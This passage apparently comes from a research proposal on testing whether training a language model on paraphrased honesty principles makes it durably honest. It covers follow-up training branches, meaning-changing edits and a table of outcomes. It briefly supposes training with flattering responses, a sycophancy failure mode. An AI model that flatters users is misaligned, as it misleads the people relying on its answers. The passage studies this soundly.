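Developers usually train a model further after teaching it a value, so the researchers could test whether honesty lasts by giving every group the same additional training and repeating the measurements. Kutasov and colleagues did something similar with four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three first trained on documents about the constitution, then on either general data, harmlessness data or conversations about the model's values. All four then had the same reinforcement learning, and the advantage from the documents and the conversations about values lasted throughout.

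The groups in the wording experiment could likewise serve as starting points for further training. One branch might continue with ordinary helpful conversations and another with reinforcement learning. A third could include a small share of flattering responses, like the conflicting examples that Baines and colleagues used. Comparisons between groups are easiest to interpret if the groups were equally honest before this training.

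The researchers must also check that the model hasn't learned to ignore principles. They can add small edits that change the meaning, such as the priority reversals of Che and Wu, to the set of paraphrases. Suppose the rate of unprompted criticism varies by two points across paraphrases of an honesty principle. If an edit that tells the model to mention flaws only when asked lowers that rate by 40 points, the model is responding to meaning much more than to phrasing. If the edit changes the rate by only three points, the small spread across paraphrases may just mean that the model isn't using the text.

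The right response to an edit depends on whether the developer wants honesty to stay fixed, so the researchers should write down the expected change for each edit before running the test.

### What would count for and against

A narrow spread of scores across wordings is not enough to show that randomization works. When Sadrieh and Štefánik put all the templates for an example into one batch, the gap between the best and worst templates shrank mainly because the best scores fell. A useful pool of wordings has to raise honesty when the principle is weakly worded or absent, and keep it high elsewhere.

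Training on one wording may also be enough. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) used a single template to teach models to draw numbers from a stated probability distribution. The researchers then tested the models with the request preceded by an unrelated sentence, phrased as a question, or written as a structured specification. For all 12 models, the fine-tuned version did better under its worst prompt than the original did under its best. A similar result for honesty would remove much of the case for a wording pool. But every test prompt asked for the skill, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a prompt doesn't ask for it.

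The possible outcomes would support different decisions:

| Result | Implication |
|---|---|
| With visible wording, paraphrases make models more honest than fixed wordings do, both under held-out families and with no principle | Evidence for randomizing the wording |
| Irrelevant prompts help as much as paraphrases | Varying the prompt helps, but rewording the principle is unnecessary |
| Varied situations help more than paraphrases at the same cost | Effort should go into situations first |
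| Models trained on one fixed wording are equally honest under every wording and with none | Little need for a pool |
| With hidden wording, a pool matches the average of models trained on its wordings separately | The pool protects against an unlucky choice but does not beat a good wording |
| With hidden wording and equally honest responses, a pool beats that average on unfamiliar requests | Evidence that variety itself helps |
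| The gain disappears after further training, or the model stops responding to changes of meaning | Evidence against relying on the pool |

The results for hidden and visible wording could easily differ, so a developer should act on the version that matches its own training data.
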